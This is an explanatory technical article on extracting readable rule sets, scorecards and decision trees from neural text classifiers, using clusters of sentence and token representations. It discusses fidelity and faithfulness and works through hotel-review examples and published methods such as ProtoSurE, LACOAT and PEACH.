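# Distilling a Neural Text Classifier into Readable Rules over Clusters of Sentences and Phrases, and Testing Their Faithfulness

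## What it means to replace a text classifier with rules

A neural text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam, toxic or harmless, or positive or negative. It learns from labelled examples and stores what it learns in millions or billions of numerical weights, which people can't interpret by reading them. Rule extraction means trying to write a short set of if-then rules that give the same labels in terms a person can check. The conditions can be single words, phrases, or clusters, which are groups of sentences or phrases that the classifier represents in similar ways.

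The classifier first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each. Its layers then recompute these vectors, mixing in information from the surrounding tokens, so that "cold" in "cold breakfast" ends up with a different vector from "cold" in "cold drinks by the pool". Such a vector is a representation, or embedding; sentences and whole documents have them too. In the last step a single vector $h(x)$ for the whole text $x$ yields a score for each label $y$, and the highest score wins:

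$$f(x) = \arg\max_y \,(w_y \cdot h(x) + b_y)$$

Here $w_y$ and $b_y$ are learned weights. The user sees a label, perhaps with a probability attached, and no reason for it.

*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives several reasons for wanting a readable version of a trained network. The first is validation, because people who depend on a system want to know how it reaches its decisions. In *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020), Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans trained a neural classifier to identify patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from their hospital discharge notes, and then extracted rules from it. The first rules relied on direct mentions of sepsis, which appeared in the notes of 70% of the septic patients and 13% of the others. These rules showed that the classifier had learned, at least in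 part, to find a diagnosis that a doctor had already written down.

The owner of a spam or moderation filter has the same worry about irrelevant words. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which extracts rules from classifiers for spam, toxicity and sentiment, recommends such audits before deployment but acknowledges that readable rules might also help an adversary probe the filter. Sometimes the law requires an explanation. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2020) cites the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to explain why they rejected a loan application.

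### Surrogates and the forms they take

The trained neural model is called the source classifier. A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to the source classifier's predictions instead of the true labels. For example, a surrogate could be ten rules fitted to the labels that a neural model gave to 5,000 hotel reviews. Surrogates can take several forms. In the examples below, "mentions dirt" means that the review contains at least one phrase from a cluster such as "dirty sheets", "stained carpet" and "filthy bathroom".

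| Form | How it gives a label | Hotel-review example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | One condition leads to one label | If the review mentions dirt, negative |
| Decision list | Rules in order; the first match decides, with a default at the end | If dirt, negative; else if friendly staff, positive; else negative |
| Decision tree | Each answer leads to another question or to a label | Dirt? If no, positive. If yes: friendly staff? If yes, positive; if no, negative |
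| Scorecard | Each condition met adds a signed weight; the total meets a threshold | Dirt −3, friendly staff +2, good location +2; positive if the total exceeds 0 |

The forms can classify the same review differently. For "Filthy bathroom, but lovely staff and a perfect location," the list stops at its first rule and returns negative. The tree also checks the staff and returns positive. The scorecard adds −3, +2 and +2 to get +1, which is also positive. In a list, one condition can override everything below it, while in a scorecard several weak signals can outweigh a strong one. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that scoring systems deliberately leave out interactions, so dirt subtracts three points whatever else the guest wrote. Intensive-care doctors and credit lenders have long used scoring systems because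 anyone can add up the points.

All of these forms are readable only when they are small, and researchers have no agreed limit on size. Ramon and colleagues allowed at most 32 rules of at most five conditions each. Gao and colleagues used scorecards with 16 conditions and logical expressions with at most five.

### One prediction or the whole model

*Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) separates local methods, which explain a particular decision, from global methods, which describe what the model has learned in general. For a hotel review, a local explanation might be the smallest set of words whose removal flips the label, such as "never again". This shows the guest why the review got its label, but tells the hotel's owner little about how the classifier will label the next ten thousand reviews. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model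 Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) objects that someone who relies on local explanations has to validate the predictions one at a time.

A rule set is a global explanation that also provides local ones, because the owner can see which rule fired for any review, or which weights were added to get the total. But the rule that fired explains the surrogate's label, so it can explain the source classifier's label only where the two labels agree.

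### The objective

Write $f$ for the source classifier, $\mathcal{D}$ for a distribution of texts, and $\mathcal{G}$ for a restricted class of rule sets, such as decision lists with at most ten rules. The task is to find

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,g(x) \neq f(x)\,]$$

The aim is to find, among the rule sets short enough to read, the one that least often disagrees with the classifier on texts of the stated kind. Fidelity is the probability that the two give the same label to such a text. In practice, we estimate it as the share of held-out texts (texts not used to build the rules) on which $g$ and $f$ agree.

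The choice of $\mathcal{D}$ matters because rules that match the classifier on English reviews from a booking site may fail on angry emails to the front desk. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which texts it was measured on. $\mathcal{G}$ must be restricted because otherwise the best choice is $g = f$, which agrees perfectly with the classifier but explains nothing.

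Gao and colleagues also consider the reverse problem, in which they fix a tolerated rate of disagreement $\delta$ and look for the smallest number of conditions that stays within it. This problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. To see why, suppose the classifier labels many texts positive and one text negative, and that none of the candidate conditions holds for the negative text. For each positive text, an error-free rule set must then include at least one condition that holds for it, because otherwise the rules could not distinguish that text from the negative one. Finding the fewest such conditions is the set-cover problem, which is known to be NP-hard. Gao and colleagues therefore rank candidate conditions by a simple score and take the top few.

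The formula uses $f(x)$ as the target instead of the true label because the rules have to explain the classifier's mistakes too. If a hotel's filter marks polite complaints as positive, rules fitted to the true labels will classify those complaints correctly and hide the filter's error from the auditor. Ramon and colleagues add that fitting to predicted labels can raise fidelity substantially.

How much it matters whether rules are fitted to the classifier's predictions or to the true labels depends on how often the classifier is wrong. The six two-label classifiers that Gao and colleagues studied were wrong on 281 of 3,300 held-out texts. Scorecards fitted to the classifiers' predictions gave the same wrong label on 66.2% of those 281. Refitting the weights to the true labels, with the same conditions, lowered this to 63.7% and left overall fidelity almost unchanged (88.8% against 88.7%).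 The difference is small, but the refit kept conditions that Gao and colleagues had chosen by looking at the classifiers' predictions, so fitting to the true labels from scratch might change more.

### Fidelity, accuracy and faithfulness

Fidelity measures how well the rules match the classifier's outputs, and accuracy measures how well they match the correct labels. Faithfulness instead concerns whether the rules name what the classifier uses to make its predictions.

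Suppose a classifier labels 100 held-out hotel reviews and gets 90 right. The rules agree with it on 95, so their fidelity is 95%. Of the five reviews where they disagree, the classifier was right on four and wrong on one, so the rules get 90 − 4 + 1 = 87 right, an accuracy of 87%. Now suppose the main rule is "if the review mentions dirt, negative", but the classifier actually responds to the word "refund", and guests who complain of dirt nearly always demand a refund too. Deleting "refund" from "The sheets were dirty and I want a refund" flips the classifier's label to positive, while the rule still returns negative. The rule is therefore unfaithful, which can't be detected from either percentage.

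A good approximation of a model mirrors its outputs but may not mirror its computation, although Bastani and colleagues claim that a good enough one does. Sushil and colleagues warn that two models can arrive at the same outputs in different ways, and Gao and colleagues measured an example. They trained a small separate model to predict, from the text alone, which of a scorecard's 16 conditions held inside the source classifier. When they also trained it on the classifier's verdicts, fidelity rose from 91.1% to 93.3%, but the match between predicted and actual conditions fell from an F1 score of 0.686 to 0.655, where 1 is perfect.

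### From networks to text

Replacing neural networks with rules is an older idea than modern text classifiers. Several methods of the late 1980s and early 1990s extracted rules from a network's individual units, and often produced rule sets too large to read. In 1995 Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, treated extraction as an ordinary learning problem in which the network can label as many new examples as needed. Their algorithm, Trepan, grows a decision tree. Before choosing each question it gathers at least 1,000 examples, generating some where there are too few in the data, and it always extends the branch that could most improve fidelity, the tree's agreement with the network. On four tasks, including heart disease and congressional votes, the trees agreed with their networks on 86% to 96% of test cases, and were more accurate than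 trees learned from the true labels. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) lists successors that prune the network's inputs first or apply the method to other kinds of network. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used a trained network to produce a tree that generalised better than one learned directly from the data. In the same year Bastani and colleagues sampled new examples for each branch of the tree, and obtained higher fidelity than a standard tree learner in all twelve of their comparisons.

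On a task of recognising promoters (stretches of DNA that switch genes on), the network was right 90.6% of the time and Trepan's tree 87.6%, but they agreed on only 85.7% of cases. With two classes, those figures imply that the tree gave the correct answer on about six in ten of the network's mistakes. This is useful if the tree will replace the network, but in an audit it hides errors that the tree should reproduce. *NN2Rules* (2022), which describes a later extraction method, reports fidelity separately for the cases that the network gets wrong, since people often want explanations in order to understand errors.

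These methods took longer to work on text. Ramon and colleagues note that researchers had mostly tested rule extraction on data with at most about 50 features. Their own collection of news posts has 41,356, and 99.87% of the entries are zero because each post contains few of the possible words. A rule about a single word therefore applies to very few texts, and earlier attempts on text needed hundreds of rules. Single words, such as "cold", are also ambiguous out of context. Phrases restore the context, but there are too many of them. For example, the 47,015-token vocabulary in one of Sushil and colleagues' datasets allows over two billion ordered pairs. When they searched for rules over frequent phrases without using the network's internals, the search failed to finish in several weeks on two of their datasets. Trepan's way of inventing examples is also hard to apply to text, because it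 draws each feature separately and words drawn that way don't form a sentence.

Clusters address both difficulties. A condition that covers thirty ways of complaining about dirt fires far more often than a condition that covers only one, and the phrases in the cluster make the condition's meaning clearer. Ramon and colleagues found that rules over grouped features imitated the original model better than rules over single features.

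### The stages of the procedure

Most published systems cover only some of the following steps.

1. Divide the texts into three sets, one to build the rules, one to tune them and one to test them, and record the source classifier's label for every text.
2. Cluster the representations of sentences and tokens from the building set.
3. Find the phrases that the classifier relies on, using attribution scores (estimates of how much a word or phrase contributed to a prediction).
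4. Give each cluster a name, and check that the name fits texts outside the sample that suggested it.
5. Fit rules to the classifier's labels on the building set, and use the tuning set to choose the number of clusters and rules.
6. Measure fidelity once, on the test set.
7. Change the texts and see whether the classifier responds as the rules predict.
8. Find the kinds of text on which the rules fail, repair the rules, and test the repaired version on fresh texts.

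The three sets are needed because choosing a setting by its score inflates that score. Someone who tries forty different numbers of clusters and keeps the best has partly fitted the rules to the quirks of the texts used for scoring. Ramon and colleagues tried between 10 and 1,000 groups of features, chose the number by fidelity on the tuning set, and kept a fifth of the data for the final test. Sushil and colleagues built their rules from the classifier's predictions on its own training texts, tuned them on a second set and scored them on a third. They argued that explaining what a model has learned should not require the test data.

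A classifier usually makes fewer mistakes on its training texts than on new ones, so building rules from the training texts gives few examples of its mistakes. An owner who mainly wants to understand the mistakes is better off building the rules from texts the classifier has never seen, if there are enough to fill all three sets.

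## Clustering the sentences and tokens as a model represents them

The conditions in the rules come from clusters of sentences or tokens. Software splits each document into these pieces, and a neural model computes a vector for each one. A clustering algorithm groups vectors that lie close together, and each cluster becomes a feature of the document, such as whether a review contains a complaint about dirt. If the hotel's building set holds 3,000 reviews of about five sentences each, the algorithm groups about 15,000 sentence vectors. With 40 clusters, each review becomes a list of 40 numbers, one per cluster.

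The split into sentences is usually crude. *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) presents ProtoSurE, which explains a language model's classifications through clusters of sentences. It cuts the text at every full stop, exclamation mark and question mark, so "Lovely staff but the bathroom was filthy" gets one vector for two opposite opinions. *Learning to Explain* (2025), an earlier version of the same paper, acknowledges that a sentence may not be self-contained in fragmented or highly technical writing. *ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) matches shorter spans inside sentences instead. Tokens are smaller still, and clustering them can separate the "cold" of a breakfast from the "cold" of a poolside drink. But 3,000 reviews of 80 tokens each contain 240,000 tokens, which is too many for some clustering algorithms.

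### The classifier's own vectors or a separate encoder's

The vectors can come from the source classifier's layers or from a separate encoder, a general-purpose model that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. This choice can change the clusters completely. In the invented example below, each vector has two numbers, the first for topic and the second for tone.

| Sentence | Separate encoder | Source classifier |
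|---|---|---|
| The sheets were dirty | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| The receptionist was rude | (6, 0) | (2, 0) |
| The sheets were spotless | (0, 2) | (0, 6) |
| The receptionist was lovely | (6, 2) | (2, 6) |

In the separate encoder's space, the sentence about dirty sheets is 2 away from the one about spotless sheets and 6 away from the one about the rude receptionist. Two clusters would therefore divide the sentences by topic, with sheets in one and receptionists in the other. In the classifier's space, the two distances are swapped, so two clusters would divide the sentences into complaints and praise.

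The difference comes from what each model's training rewards. A classifier with two labels returns "positive" when

$$(w_+ - w_-)\cdot h(x) + (b_+ - b_-) > 0$$

so only the part of $h(x)$ that lies along the direction $w_+ - w_-$ affects the label. Training pushes positive and negative texts apart along that direction, and gives the classifier little reason to keep sheets apart from receptionists. A separate encoder's training does give a reason, because the two sentences mean different things.

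Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, measured this merging. BERT is a general-purpose language model, and fine-tuning means training such a model further on labelled examples of one task. For questions with 50 possible labels, they counted how many non-overlapping clusters they needed if each could hold only one label. Fine-tuning reduced the number from 399 to 51 for the smallest version of BERT, and from 162 to 51 for the largest version they tested. After fine-tuning, the examples of nearly every label were therefore in a single region per label. These counts show how much variety within a label the classifier can squeeze together, but because the clustering used the labels, they don't show what an algorithm without labels would find.

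Both kinds of vector can produce bad conditions. If a cluster mixes mentions of dirty sheets and spotless sheets, it can't predict the label, because the classifier treats its members in opposite ways. Another cluster might hold every complaint and predict the label very well, but the owner would learn almost nothing from the resulting rule, "if the review contains a complaint, negative". This second problem is common. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) clustered the last-layer vectors of models fine-tuned on film reviews. In 78% of the clusters from BERT, and 95% of those from RoBERTa, a similar model, at least 90% of the members came from reviews with the same label.

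Using more clusters helps in either case, but the separate encoder's clusters split by topic before tone, and the classifier's do the reverse. An owner can also combine the two by grouping the building sentences by the label the classifier gives them, then clustering the separate encoder's vectors within each group. In the example, this puts all four sentences in different clusters. However, the classifier must then label single sentences after learning from whole reviews.

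A clear advantage of clustering the classifier's own vectors is that the clusters describe something the classifier computes. A cluster from a separate encoder may only correlate with what the classifier uses, as dirt did with "refund" in the earlier example. But rules over the classifier's own vectors can't run without the classifier, and a company that sells access to a model may not reveal its vectors. ProtoSurE uses a separate encoder, so Wei and colleagues could apply it to GPT-4o-mini, which is a closed model of this kind.

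The choice of separate encoder seems to matter little. Wei and colleagues tried five, and average agreement with the language models ranged only from 88.8% to 89.5%. They did not include the language models' own vectors in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much agreement is lost by using a separate encoder. An owner with access to the classifier can cluster both kinds of vector and compare the resulting rules on the tuning set.

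### Choosing a layer and a sentence vector

Someone who uses the classifier's own vectors also has to choose a layer. Most of the evidence about this choice comes from research on "latent concepts", which are clusters of token vectors. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) introduced the method of running many sentences through the model, collecting every word's vector at one layer, clustering the vectors and inspecting the words in each cluster.

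Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, applied the method to three models before and after fine-tuning. They called a cluster positive if at least 95% of its words came from sentences with a positive label, and defined negative clusters likewise. Before fine-tuning on sentiment, all clusters at every layer were neutral. Afterwards, the lower layers still held general groupings, such as parts of speech, but many clusters in the upper layers had become positive or negative. Hate-speech classifiers showed the same shift, but classifiers for natural language inference, which decide whether one sentence follows from another, did not. Durrani and colleagues suggest that single words indicate the label in sentiment and hate speech, whereas inference depends on how two sentences relate.

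They also tested whether the words in these clusters affect the output. They took words from the five most strongly polarised clusters for each label and added them, one at a time, to the start of texts with the opposite prediction. With BERT, this flipped 41% to 45% of the sentiment predictions. With ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, words from toxic clusters flipped up to 91.5% of harmless texts to toxic, but words from harmless clusters never flipped a toxic text. A hate-speech rule over these clusters would therefore need to check for toxic clusters and otherwise label the text harmless.

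Clusters can change abruptly from general groupings to groupings by label, and the layer at which this happens varies between models, so no fixed layer number will suit every classifier. Yu and colleagues measured how often the most influential token in a film review belonged to a cluster dominated by the predicted label. In BERT, it did so for 32% of reviews at layer 9 and for more than 99% at layer 10. In RoBERTa, the figure was already above 99% at layer 9. Durrani and colleagues found polarised clusters in ALBERT from layer 3 onwards.

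For readable rules, the best layer is probably near this change, where clusters have begun to predict the label but don't yet just duplicate it. In an example from RoBERTa, Yu and colleagues found that the layer-0 cluster for one negative review held comparative and superlative adjectives of both sentiments, the layer-6 cluster held negative adjectives and adverbs, and the layer-12 cluster held whole reviews similar to the input. They judged the last layer the most informative about the prediction, but the layer-6 cluster may be easier to name as a condition in a rule.

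New texts are also harder to assign to clusters at the last layer. Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to assign vectors to the existing clusters and tested it on held-out vectors. For BERT on sentiment, it chose the right cluster 97% of the time at layer 5 but only 68% at layer 12. At layer 12, the right cluster was among its top five choices 94% of the time, so most errors seem to be between close neighbours. These errors do little harm unless the neighbours differ in meaning, for example if one means "complaint about dirt" and another means "complaint about price".

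To cluster sentences, the owner must choose how to compute a vector for each one. BERT-style classifiers add a special token at the start of the text, and its last-layer vector usually serves as $h(x)$ for the whole document. The owner can run each sentence through the classifier separately and use this vector, but a sentence like "It was not." means little without the one before it. Running the whole review and averaging the token vectors within each sentence preserves the context, but a furious opening can then affect the vectors of neutral sentences that follow. A plain average also gives "the" as much weight as "filthy". ProtoSurE gives influential tokens more weight to correct for this.

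### k-means and Ward's criterion

Suppose the vectors are $z_1,\dots,z_N$ and the owner wants $K$ clusters $C_1,\dots,C_K$. The k-means algorithm looks for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between the vectors and the centres of their clusters:

$$\min_{C_1,\dots,C_K}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i\in C_k}\lVert z_i-\mu_k\rVert^2$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average of the vectors in cluster $k$. The algorithm starts from $K$ guessed centres, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, recomputes the centres as averages, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing.

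The clusters k-means finds can depend on its starting centres. If it starts with the dirty sheets (0, 0) and the rude receptionist (6, 0) as centres in the separate encoder's space, the spotless sheets join the first and the lovely receptionist joins the second. The new centres are (0, 1) and (6, 1), each of the four vectors lies at a squared distance of 1 from its centre, and the total is 4. If it starts instead with the dirty sheets and the spotless sheets (0, 2), the rude receptionist joins the dirty sheets and the lovely one joins the spotless sheets. The centres move to (3, 0) and (3, 2), no vector changes cluster, and the algorithm stops with a total of 36. Because k-means can stop at a worse clustering like this, people run it from several starting points and keep the one with the lowest total. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP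 Models*, used ten starting points.

Agglomerative clustering needs no starting guess. It begins with every vector in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges two clusters. Ward's criterion picks the pair $A$ and $B$ whose merger adds least to the same sum of squares:

$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2$$

For two single vectors, this increase is half their squared distance. Merging the two sentences about sheets adds $\tfrac12 \times 4 = 2$ to the total, and so does merging the two about receptionists, while merging the two complaints would add 18. Ward's method therefore merges the sheets pair and the receptionists pair first and reaches the grouping with a total of 4. Merging the two remaining clusters would add $\tfrac{2\times2}{4}\times 36 = 36$. The full sequence of mergers forms a tree, and cutting it at different heights gives coarse or fine clusters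 without running the algorithm again.

k-means suits clusters that are roughly round and similar in size, as *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) notes. The same paper says that agglomerative clustering makes no assumption about shape, and can stop at a chosen distance instead of a chosen number. That freedom depends on the merging criterion, however. Ward's uses the same sum of squares as k-means and so also favours compact clusters.

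Hawasly and colleagues compared k-means with Ward's method on the same vectors from fine-tuned BERT models. They counted the clusters in which at least 95% of the words belonged to a single human-defined category, a kind of matching used earlier in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022). For parts of speech, 60.2% of the k-means clusters met this threshold, compared with 47.8% of Ward's. k-means also did better on the other two sets of categories, by 12 and 3 percentage points. Ward's method produced more small clusters and a few very large ones. Grouping words by grammar is very different from grouping hotel complaints, but these results don't suggest that Ward's method produces clusters good enough to justify the extra computing resources it needs.

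Agglomerative clustering can need much more memory than k-means because it compares every vector with every other. Durrani and colleagues needed 400 gigabytes to cluster 250,000 vectors of 768 numbers each. The hotel's 240,000 tokens would need about as much. Its 15,000 sentences form only 112 million pairs, which take less than a gigabyte to store, so the owner can use either algorithm for sentences but would probably choose k-means for tokens.

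### How many clusters, and whether they are stable

Two standard methods try to read the number of clusters from the vectors. The elbow method plots the k-means total against $K$ and looks for the point where it stops falling steeply. For the four sentences in the separate encoder's space, the lowest totals for one to four clusters are 40, 4, 2 and 0, so the elbow is clearly at two. The silhouette method compares each vector's average distance $a$ to the rest of its own cluster with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other cluster:

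$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means well-separated clusters, and a score near 0 means overlapping ones. With two clusters, each of the four sentences scores 0.68.

These methods rarely give such clear answers on real representations. Durrani and colleagues tried both and found no reliable pattern. They chose 600 clusters because using 600 to 1,000 avoided both a few huge clusters and a mass of tiny ones. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* had used 1,000 for a similar reason. In *Unsupervised Key-phrase Extraction and Clustering for Classification Scheme in Scientific Publications* (2021), the silhouette score peaked at 89 clusters for a version of k-means but had not yet peaked at 100 for agglomerative clustering. The paper also reports that the clusters overlapped. If the vectors form a continuous cloud, there is no true number of clusters.

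An owner who wants rules can choose the number of clusters by how it affects the rules. *Learning to Explain* reports that, on hotel reviews, ProtoSurE agreed with the language model Llama-3.1-8B 96.7% of the time with 10 clusters, 98.0% with 40 and 98.2% with 100. Forty clusters look like plenty here, and someone who has to read and name every cluster might well accept 1.3 points less agreement and use only 10. For consumer complaints, agreement was still rising at 100 clusters.

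A cluster that appears in only one run is a poor basis for a rule. To check whether clusters recur, the owner can cluster again from new starting points and on random subsets of the reviews, then compare the groupings with the adjusted Rand index. The index is based on the number of sentence pairs that both groupings put together. It equals 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. The two k-means results above, one by topic and one by tone, score −0.5 because no pair of sentences shares a cluster in both.

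A single score can hide instability in a few important clusters, so each cluster needs its own check. Suppose a dirt cluster has 120 sentences, its closest match in the second run has 110, and they share 100. Their overlap is $100/(120+110-100)=0.77$, and the owner would want to see similar values in most runs. Durrani and colleagues repeated their analysis with 600 and 1,000 clusters and found the same patterns across layers. This supports their general claims about layers, but doesn't show that any particular cluster would reappear in a new sample.

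Clustering also needs enough text. When Yu and colleagues reduced their data below 1,000 texts, the clusters became sparse and lost coherence. The hotel's 3,000 reviews exceed that figure, but a rare complaint such as bedbugs may still appear too seldom to form a cluster.

### From clusters to features of a document

Each cluster $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$, and a new sentence with vector $h_i$ matches the cluster to the degree given by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A threshold $\tau$ decides what counts as a match. For a document with sentences $h_1,\dots,h_M$, the owner can then record

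$$m_k=\max_i \cos(h_i,\mu_k),\qquad n_k=\#\{i:\cos(h_i,\mu_k)\ge\tau\},\qquad p_k=\mathbb{1}[\,n_k\ge1\,]$$

where $m_k$ is the highest similarity, $n_k$ the number of matching sentences, and $p_k$ is 1 if there is any match and 0 otherwise. If a review's four sentences have similarities of 0.85, 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to the dirt cluster and the threshold is 0.6, the highest similarity is 0.85, the count is 2 and dirt is present.

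Presence is the easiest to read, because a person can check "mentions dirt" against the review. A count separates one complaint from five, but it also grows with the length of the review. The highest similarity keeps the most information, but a condition like "similarity to dirt above 0.63" is hard to verify by eye. The threshold matters because k-means assigns every sentence to a cluster, however poor the fit. Without it, "We arrived on Tuesday" could count as a complaint.

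All these features discard the order of the sentences. "The room was filthy. They apologised and moved us to a suite" has the same features as a review with the same two sentences in reverse order. *Learning to Explain* lists this among ProtoSurE's limitations.

### ProtoSurE

ProtoSurE (short for Prototype-based Surrogate Explanations) carries this approach from raw text to a predicted label. It needs a set of texts and the labels that a language model gave them, but no true labels. A separate encoder turns each sentence into token vectors. Another method supplies the tokens' attribution scores for the language model's prediction. ProtoSurE rescales the scores so that they sum to 1 within the sentence, and feeds them into an attention layer, which mixes the token vectors:

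$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}+\hat r\right),\qquad c=AV$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are matrices computed from the token vectors, $d$ is the dimension of each vector, and $\hat r$ holds the rescaled scores. The softmax turns each row into positive weights that sum to 1, so a token with a high attribution score receives more attention. ProtoSurE then averages the attention that each token $j$ receives, passes these averages through a second softmax to get weights $\alpha_j$, and forms the sentence vector $h=\sum_j\alpha_j c_j$.

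The final weights are nearly equal, because the softmax is taken over averages that all lie between 0 and 1. For example, if one token in a ten-token sentence receives 40% of the attention and the others share the rest equally, its final weight is about 13%, compared with 10% in a plain average. This may be why the attribution scores raised average agreement by only 0.6 to 0.8 points, depending on the language model.

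Next, k-means clusters the sentence vectors from the training texts, and the cluster centres become the initial "prototypes". The training sentence closest to each prototype serves as its description. For a new text, ProtoSurE computes the cosine similarity between every sentence and every prototype, multiplies each similarity by the prototype's learned weight for each label, and adds up the results over all sentences. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype whose weight for "positive" is 0.95, so it adds 0.87 to the positive score. Sentences about helpful staff and a good breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45, and the total of 2.02 is higher than the negative score of 0.45.

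Training adjusts the weights, and optionally the prototypes, to reduce a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{CE}(\hat y,\tilde y)\;-\;\frac{0.1}{P}\sum_{k}\max_i\,\mathrm{sim}(h_i,p_k)\;+\;\frac{0.1}{P(P-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\lvert p_i^\top p_j\rvert$$

The cross-entropy term, CE, penalises disagreement between ProtoSurE's prediction $\tilde y$ and the language model's label $\hat y$. The second term pulls each of the $P$ prototypes $p_k$ towards at least one real sentence, and the third pushes the prototypes apart to avoid duplicates. Letting the prototypes move during training raised average agreement by about one point, from 89.7% to 90.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. But a moved prototype is no longer the centre of its original cluster, so its closest sentence may describe it less well.

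Wei and colleagues tested ProtoSurE on four open language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and on four datasets: film reviews, hotel reviews, encyclopedia entries and consumer complaints. Its average agreement with the language models was 89.6%, ranging from 98.7% for one model on hotel reviews to 70.2% for another on encyclopedia entries, even though the entries had only four possible labels. ProtoSurE also had the best average rank on measures of how the model's prediction changes when sentences are deleted.

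It needed few examples. With 128 hotel reviews and Llama-3.1-8B's labels for them, agreement reached 96.5%, against 98.4% with 1,024 reviews. A few examples may be enough to fit useful weights because the separate encoder has already learned from a vast amount of other text which sentences resemble each other. This result doesn't contradict Yu and colleagues' finding that clusters lose coherence below 1,000 texts, because high agreement doesn't show that each prototype stands for a group of sentences that a person would recognise.

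The number of prototypes is another reason to doubt that the explanations are readable. Wei and colleagues tried between 10 and 4,000 prototypes and found that most of their deletion measures improved with more, particularly up to 1,000. Every sentence has some similarity to every prototype, so the score for one label of a five-sentence review is a sum of 100 products with 20 prototypes, and of 20,000 products with 4,000. Showing only the largest few products is easier to read but leaves out most of the sum. By comparison, the scorecards that Gao and colleagues built had 16 conditions in all.

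High agreement doesn't seem to require so many. *Learning to Explain* tried only 10 to 100 prototypes, recommended 20 to 40, and reported the same average agreement of 89.6%. Someone who wants readable rules can therefore start with a few dozen clusters, replace the similarities with present-or-absent features, and measure how much this lowers agreement.

### Explaining single predictions with clusters

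Yu and colleagues use clusters to explain individual predictions. Their method, LACOAT, first clusters the training vectors with Ward's criterion, keeping at most 20 occurrences of each word to limit computation. For a new text, it computes attribution scores and selects the top tokens that together account for half of the total. It then assigns each selected token's vector to a cluster and shows the user that cluster's members. A language model writes a short description of what those members have in common with the input.

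Four annotators judged explanations of 50 predictions. A majority found the cluster relevant in 48 cases and helpful for understanding the prediction in 44. The written descriptions did less well, and helped mostly when the classifier was correct. In one case, BERT labelled a negative film review positive, but the reviews in the matching cluster mixed praise with disappointment, so a user who saw them would have reason to doubt the label.

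To check that the clusters matter to the classifier, Yu and colleagues subtracted the average vector of the chosen cluster from the text's last-layer vector and let the classifier predict again. With RoBERTa, this changed 44% of the sentiment predictions and 46% of the toxicity predictions, while subtracting a random vector of the same length changed about 0.1%. This test is too easy to pass. A text's vector lies close to the average of its own cluster, so the subtraction removes most of the vector, and accuracy on sentiment fell to 56%, not far above chance. A random vector in hundreds of dimensions has almost no component along the direction that decides the label. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) instead removes only the part of the text's vector that points in the cluster's direction.

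The same clusters could serve as conditions in a global set of rules, but LACOAT doesn't fit one.

### PEACH and clusters of dimensions

*PEACH* (Cao, Han and Chung, 2024) also combines clustering with a readable model, but it clusters the dimensions of the vectors instead of the texts. A fine-tuned model such as BERT represents each document with 768 numbers, which can be arranged as a table with one row per document and one column per dimension. PEACH groups columns that rise and fall together, using k-means or correlations, and replaces each group with its average. This usually leaves between 10 and 100 numbers per document, and an ordinary decision-tree algorithm fits a tree to them.

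Unlike a cluster of sentences, a group of dimensions has no members that a person can read, so a condition in a PEACH tree amounts to a numerical test, such as whether the average of group 17 is above 0.3. To make the tree readable, Cao and colleagues give each node a word cloud of the most distinctive words in the documents that pass through it. The cloud describes those documents, not the test that sent them there. If guests who complain of dirt usually mention refunds, "refund" will appear in the cloud whether or not the node's test responds to it. Even so, 26 judges preferred these trees to two widely used methods that explain single predictions through words, choosing PEACH in at least 84% of comparisons on all four datasets.

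Size is also a problem. The best single tree for sorting BBC news into five topics has only 7 rules, but the one for IMDB film reviews has 702. For medical abstracts in 23 categories, the best single tree has 616 rules and an accuracy of 56.6%, while a forest of ten trees reaches 65.1%. Cao and colleagues consider the forests too crowded to display.

The PEACH paper judges its method by accuracy on the true labels, which can't show how well the method mirrors the model. On a test of 500 questions, the paper reports 87.0% accuracy for BERT and 97.8% for the forest built from BERT's vectors. The forest is more accurate, but it must disagree with BERT on at least 54 of the questions.

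## Finding the phrases the classifier relies on

A cluster of sentences can show the hotel's owner that complaints about dirt affect the classifier's prediction, but not which words in those complaints affect it. Phrases give the rules more specific conditions. An n-gram is a phrase of n consecutive words, such as "won't be back". A skipgram is a phrase whose words must appear in order but may have a few other words between them, so "never … again" matches "never stay here again".

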